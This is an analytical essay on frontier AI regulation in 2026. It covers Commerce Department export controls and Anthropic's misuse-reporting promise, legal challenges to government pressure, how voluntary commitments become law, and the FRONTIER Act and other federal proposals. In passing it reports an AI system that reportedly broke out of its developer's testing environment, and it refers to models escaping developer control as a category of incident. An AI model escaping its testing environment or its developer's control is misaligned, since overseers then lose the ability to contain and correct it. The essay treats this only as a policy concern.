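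The signatories have since agreed that by December 31, 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). In early December, several signatories also joined ten voluntary British principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

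### How far may officials push?

Officials may try to persuade a company or enforce the law against it, but the Constitution limits what they can demand under threat of official action.

The leading recent case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, had urged insurers to cut ties with the gun-rights group. The group alleged she had also offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it complied. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the allegation was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment by using her power over insurers to punish the group's speech.

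Lutnick made a clear threat in June. He had direct power over Anthropic's exports and invoked criminal penalties, and the company complied the same day. But *Vullo* is a poor fit. It concerns threats meant to punish or suppress speech, and Lutnick's stated aim was to keep a hacking tool from foreign spies. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. A promise to report misuse does make Anthropic say something, but laws often require businesses to give regulators facts.

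Anthropic might do better by arguing that the government retaliated against it for its views. Earlier in 2026, the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. A federal judge struck down that designation in August, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, Axios reported. The company is still fighting a second Pentagon designation.

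To win a similar case over the June controls, Anthropic would have to show that Lutnick imposed them because of that dispute. Officials' complaints about the company's attitude would help. But Amazon's warning gave officials a separate reason to act, even if they overreacted. They also mostly criticized how Anthropic had responded to a security problem.

The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions stops the government from making people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could refuse altogether. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a landowner who wanted a building permit. The government may demand money or land from such an owner only if the requirement is closely related to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportional to it.

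Anthropic may have a right at stake in its customer records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. If Lutnick meant that Anthropic must hand over names and conversations whenever it finds "any malicious activity," he was asking for similar access in return for lifting the controls.

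How well this argument works depends on how broadly officials read the promise. Reports about foreign intelligence services relate closely to the risk that Lutnick cited, but a petty fraudster's transcripts in Ohio do not. However, courts have mostly applied the *Koontz* test to land. Anthropic has also publicly supported mandatory incident reporting, so it would struggle to show that it had agreed unwillingly.

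Winning in court might not help Anthropic much either, because Lutnick could reconsider the controls once the company was released from its promise. The gun-rights group won at the Supreme Court, but in 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from its claim for damages. A company that needs the government's approval again for its next model usually loses less by keeping an uncomfortable promise than by challenging it.

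### Speed, secrecy and changes of government

The best argument for making rules this way is speed. Lutnick obtained Anthropic's promises 18 days after imposing the controls, while California took two legislative sessions to pass SB 53, which covers hardly any misuse. Officials can also revise a voluntary arrangement as models change, without waiting for a legislature. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the September pact as a largely positive step toward self-regulation that leaves important questions open.

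But a promise extracted from one company does not bind its rivals. OpenAI also had to negotiate the release of GPT-5.6, yet no comparable letter about reporting malicious activity is public. If Anthropic reports criminals and a competitor does not, the criminals have a reason to switch. Anthropic also pays to investigate them and may lose customers who value privacy.

Secrecy makes this worse because other developers cannot copy terms they haven't seen, and customers cannot tell what Anthropic has agreed to disclose about them. Even when Lutnick publicly approved of Anthropic, he spoke about trust rather than terms, telling Axios in September that "We trust Anthropic" and that the company was "back on the right side." The next day Tom Brown, the Anthropic executive who had helped repair the relationship, appeared with Lutnick at a meeting of G20 ministers and praised Trump's post in support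 of data centers. That does not show that praise was part of the deal, but when nobody has published the terms, a company has reason to think that general friendliness might count.

An official who can withhold permission can also ask for things that have little to do with security. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses, though such a payment does not make the chips safer to sell.

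Such promises also depend on who holds office. Lutnick's successor could forget the June letter, or decide that "any malicious activity" covers every phishing email. The successor could impose that broader reading without any change in the law, and Anthropic would have little chance to appeal.

Pressure is easiest to justify in the first weeks of an emergency, when officials need a company's help before anyone can write a rule. After that, the department should publish the terms and set an end date. If Anthropic's reporting promise expired in June 2027, officials and Congress would have to decide by then whether to impose it on OpenAI and Google too.

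## How do voluntary commitments become law?

Congress would have precedents for imposing Anthropic's reporting promise on every frontier developer. Since 2023, governments have turned several voluntary commitments by technology companies into legal duties, such as publishing safety plans. But legislators have mostly left out the promises that would cost companies the most, such as holding back a dangerous model.

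### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Nine more companies joined later. One commitment was to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments, including about "attempts to circumvent safeguards," which resembled what Anthropic promised Lutnick three years later. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

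President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 that October. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they were training models with more than 10^26 operations. Only some of the July promises became duties:

| Promise of July 2023 | What the October order required |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | Report the results of such tests to the government |
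| Protect unreleased model weights | Report who holds the weights and how the company protects them |
| Publish models' capabilities and limits | Nothing public; the reports went to the government |
| Label AI-made images and audio | Nothing from developers; Commerce would write guidance |
| Let outsiders find and report flaws | Nothing |
| Share information on attempts to circumvent safeguards | Nothing |

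The order mostly turned promises to act into duties to tell the government about those actions. Its closest provision to misuse reporting would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help hackers. Commerce proposed a rule for this in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump took office.

Commerce did collect some test results from developers, and in September 2024 it proposed making the reports quarterly. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never finished the quarterly reporting rule either. CSIS found that most state frontier bills still use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations as their reference point.

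### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. Twenty companies eventually signed, and they had until a summit in Paris in February 2025 to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, so for them the promise largely described existing practice. Shortly after the deadline, about a dozen of the signatories had published a framework.

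California's SB 53 made the promise compulsory for large developers in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. The EU's AI Act is less direct. It requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, and those that sign the Code of Practice do this by adopting a framework.

Later rules mostly dropped the strictest Seoul commitment, in which signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it considers risks when deciding whether to release a model. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of high-risk models, but legislators removed the ban. The EU code kept more of the commitment, since its signatories agree to proceed only if they judge a model's risks acceptable.

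Incident reporting, by contrast, is in the laws but was not among the Seoul promises or in the framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators in 2025. CSIS notes that SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required reports within 72 hours. So legislators can require reports that companies never offered to make, and Congress would not have to wait for Anthropic and the Commerce Department to agree on what "malicious activity" means.

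### The EU's disinformation code

Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first companies to sign the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. They promised, for example, to close fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent. In 2020, the European Commission reviewed the code and found it hard to tell whether the companies had kept their promises, partly because they had no common indicators to report against. The 2022 version contained 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, with shared indicators for reporting on them.

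The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted the same year, gave the disinformation code more force. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and to pay for independent audits every year. In February 2025, the Commission recognized the code as an official code of conduct under the act, starting that July. Auditors now check whether platforms keep the commitments they signed. A platform that breaks the code does not automatically break the law, but following the code helps it show that it is reducing risks. Regulators may also consider an unexplained refusal to participate.

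Companies withdrew some commitments as the code came closer to gaining legal force. Twitter left the code in May 2023, three months before the act's main duties began to apply to the largest platforms. The code envisaged fact-checks in search results and on YouTube videos, but in January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add them. Each signatory chooses which commitments to accept, so when the code gained legal force, it bound companies to less than they had signed up to in 2022.

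The same could happen to the June promises. If the Commerce Department announced that it would make them enforceable, Anthropic's lawyers would have good reason to seek narrower wording than "any malicious activity" before it did so.

### Which promises survive?

Four things could help a voluntary commitment become law: large companies already do what it describes, its wording is specific, some event creates pressure to legislate, and a legislature is able to act. The commitments of 2023 and 2024 offer a rough test of whether these factors matter.

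| Promise | Existing practice? | Specific wording? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, at three leading developers | Yes, with a deadline | Became law in three states |
| Label AI-made images and audio | Partly | Fairly | Became law in California and the EU |
| Report test results to the government | Developers already ran such tests | Yes, once the order defined it | Lapsed when Trump revoked the order |
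| Hold back a model with intolerable risks | Mostly on paper | Partly, since companies set their own thresholds | Dropped in New York; kept in the EU code |
| Share attempts to circumvent safeguards | Some informal sharing | No | Never became a legal duty of its own |

The reporting duty in Biden's order was specific and matched what developers were already doing, but it lapsed because one president could cancel another's order. The June promises have the same weakness. Congress has never enacted a replacement for the reporting duty.

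Clear wording is not enough to make a developer keep an expensive promise. Publishing a framework takes a large developer some staff time, while holding back a finished model could lose it billions of dollars and its lead over competitors. Reporting misuse falls between the two because it costs money and may lose the company some customers, but does not stop it from selling anything.

A triggering event seems to matter less than one might expect. California passed SB 53 without a prior AI disaster. Governor Newsom's veto of an earlier, stricter bill and the expert report he then commissioned did more to shape the law than any incident did.

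These cases mostly fit CSIS's finding that modest bills close to industry practice became law while stronger ones failed. But California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and only the governor's veto stopped it. Illinois also required outside audits after legislators in California and New York removed similar requirements from their bills. A strong measure can therefore become law if a legislature and a governor both want it.

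The three state laws are also weaker evidence than they look, because they are not independent. CSIS describes a possible "lock-in effect," in which other states moved quickly toward SB 53's wording once it was settled. If California had included ordinary misuse in its definition of a critical safety incident, New York and Illinois might have copied that too.

Some of the conditions for a law on misuse reporting are in place. Anthropic and OpenAI already investigate dangerous users and tell the authorities about some of them, and Tumbler Ridge has put pressure on politicians, at least in Canada. A law still needs specific wording and a legislature willing and able to pass it.

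### The federal proposals of 2026

Members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed several federal laws this year, two of which are stages of the same proposal. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards as well as frontier models. In July, the two sponsors reworked the part on frontier models and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act.

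The others are separate:

| Proposal | Status | Misuse reporting | Release standards | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 4 | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act replaced its frontier part | Modeled on the state laws | Would write CAISI and its evaluations into law | Three-year override of laws on AI development |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June 25 | Introduced in the House | Possibly; Commerce would set the thresholds | None reported | No override reported |
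| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | In House committees | Only when it contributes to a catastrophe | Minimum rules for safety frameworks, and outside assessors | Overrides state rules on the same subjects |
| Senate duty-of-care talks | No text published by mid-September | None reported | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks; power to block a release | Would override state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Shown to lawmakers by October | Outside evaluators would report imminent risks | Courts could suspend a model | Would override some state rules |

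Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. It would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would have to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours. It would also decide which models the law covers and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. Whether the law covers ordinary misuse could therefore depend on the rules officials write later.

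By early October, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, had also proposed a framework for frontier AI. She was not one of the three senators leading the duty-of-care talks.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of these proposals. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred. The act's definition of an incident is similar to the states', except that stolen model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had a much harder time arguing that it did not need to report the Hugging Face breach.

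That breach also gave the bill some publicity. In Rep. Lori Trahan's announcement, a supporter cited an advanced AI system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" that week. But the sponsors had published their draft more than six weeks earlier, so the breach did not prompt the bill.

The bill would change less for misuse. A user's crime would still count only if it did harm on the scale that the state laws require. The bill does add "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons. If a gang closely directed a model to help build malware that caused $2 billion in damage, the developer would have to report it, provided the model's help was not publicly available elsewhere. The state laws would probably exclude this case because the gang supervised the model closely. The Chinese espionage campaign and nearly all of the extortion in the companies' threat reports would still not have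 to be reported.

The fines are also larger, up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. A report 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million, which would encourage companies to report doubtful cases.

For releases, the under secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, with public notice and comment. That process would be far more open than the August framework. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it.

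That test is simple in principle but very hard to apply. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. It passes if the chance of disaster is 1 percent, for an expected loss of $10 billion, and fails if the chance is 6 percent, for an expected loss of $60 billion. Nobody can currently measure such a chance accurately enough to tell 1 percent from 6. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar problem with OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, noting that its main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

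The bill would also give the commerce secretary a formal power to stop a model, with protections for developers that Anthropic did not have in June. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could get an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

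The summary calls this the only way federal officials can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick justified the June controls by citing the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the new limits did not apply.

Anthropic's own draft would restrict officials more. According to Politico's reporting, summarized in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and could do so only if there were an imminent risk of harm on that same scale. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators paid by the developers would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Anthropic has a clear interest in these limits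 after June, but requiring a judge's approval would also protect its competitors from a secretary who acted on weak evidence.

The Senate negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, have considered a broader approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and a power to block unsafe releases, with companies able to challenge those blocks in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that they were also debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. Such a power could cover misuse indirectly, since officials might ask how a developer detects terrorists among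 its users.

### The dispute over state law

The proposals differ most over how much state law they would replace. The White House wants a national law that has few requirements and overrides state AI laws, arguing that regulation slows American companies and helps China. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework.

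As a compromise, the June draft proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also cited a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three state frontier AI laws.

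The FRONTIER Act's override of state law is narrower and has no three-year limit. It would stop states from regulating transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but would leave them free to protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and help enforce the law. Rep. Lori Trahan says the narrower wording won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group.

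That wording could still matter a great deal for misuse. Illinois, for example, might want to require developers to report ransomware gangs or users who seem to be planning a shooting. It could pass such a law if the override covers only incidents involving catastrophic risk, but not if the override covers all incident reporting by frontier developers, even though federal law would not require those reports either. Congress could avoid this gap by adding a sentence that lets states require misuse reports that federal law does not.

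Developers have generally preferred federal rules, but for different reasons and with different conditions:

- OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023. By March 2025 it was proposing that companies which voluntarily worked with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. Its more recent proposal for a federal law includes outside audits and tests for severe risks.
- Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, although it said it would prefer a federal standard. Its draft bill would override some state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluations.
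- Google asked the administration in March 2025 to support a federal override of state laws on frontier models, arguing that a patchwork would slow innovation.
- Meta, then the leading American developer of open-weight models, opposed SB 1047 in 2024. It argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models openly by making them responsible for what others did with them.

Open-weight developers could easily meet a duty to report misuse they know about, but they could not meet a duty to search for it once people had downloaded the model. The FRONTIER Act would instead affect them at release, because publishing a model's weights is one of the changes that can require a new report on the model's risks.

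Critics are divided too. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law would help only if it replaced the states' rules with a single standard, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, calls for strengthening the bill before Congress passes it. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research group, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in comments published by Capitol Releases, but also wanted improvements.

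Three states have nearly identical laws, so companies face few conflicting requirements, and CSIS points out that Congress is borrowing its ideas from those states. A single federal standard would still be simpler for companies, but the case for overriding state law will be stronger once the federal law requires at least as much as the laws it replaces. The state laws require little misuse reporting, so a federal law could easily match them on that.

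None of these proposals is close to passing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members had no consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Bills that have not passed will expire when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

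Democrats will then control both chambers, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. The most likely federal law is therefore a compromise that overrides state rules, as the White House wants, and requires the audits and incident reports that Democrats want. It could easily leave out ordinary misuse, because neither side has made that a priority.

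### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so the compact could reach developers that no single law covers. But G20 declarations do not bind their members, and a text that both the United States and China accept may be vague. The compact would probably have to work as the Seoul commitments did, by giving national legislators wording to copy. Britain itself may be slow to copy it. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee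 called for one in September.

The compact goes further than the Seoul commitments by including incidents. If its drafters want it to help with misuse, they will have to define "incident" to include what users do as well as what models do. They could also agree on which office in each country should receive a warning about a user there, although the Stored Communications Act would still limit what American companies could send.
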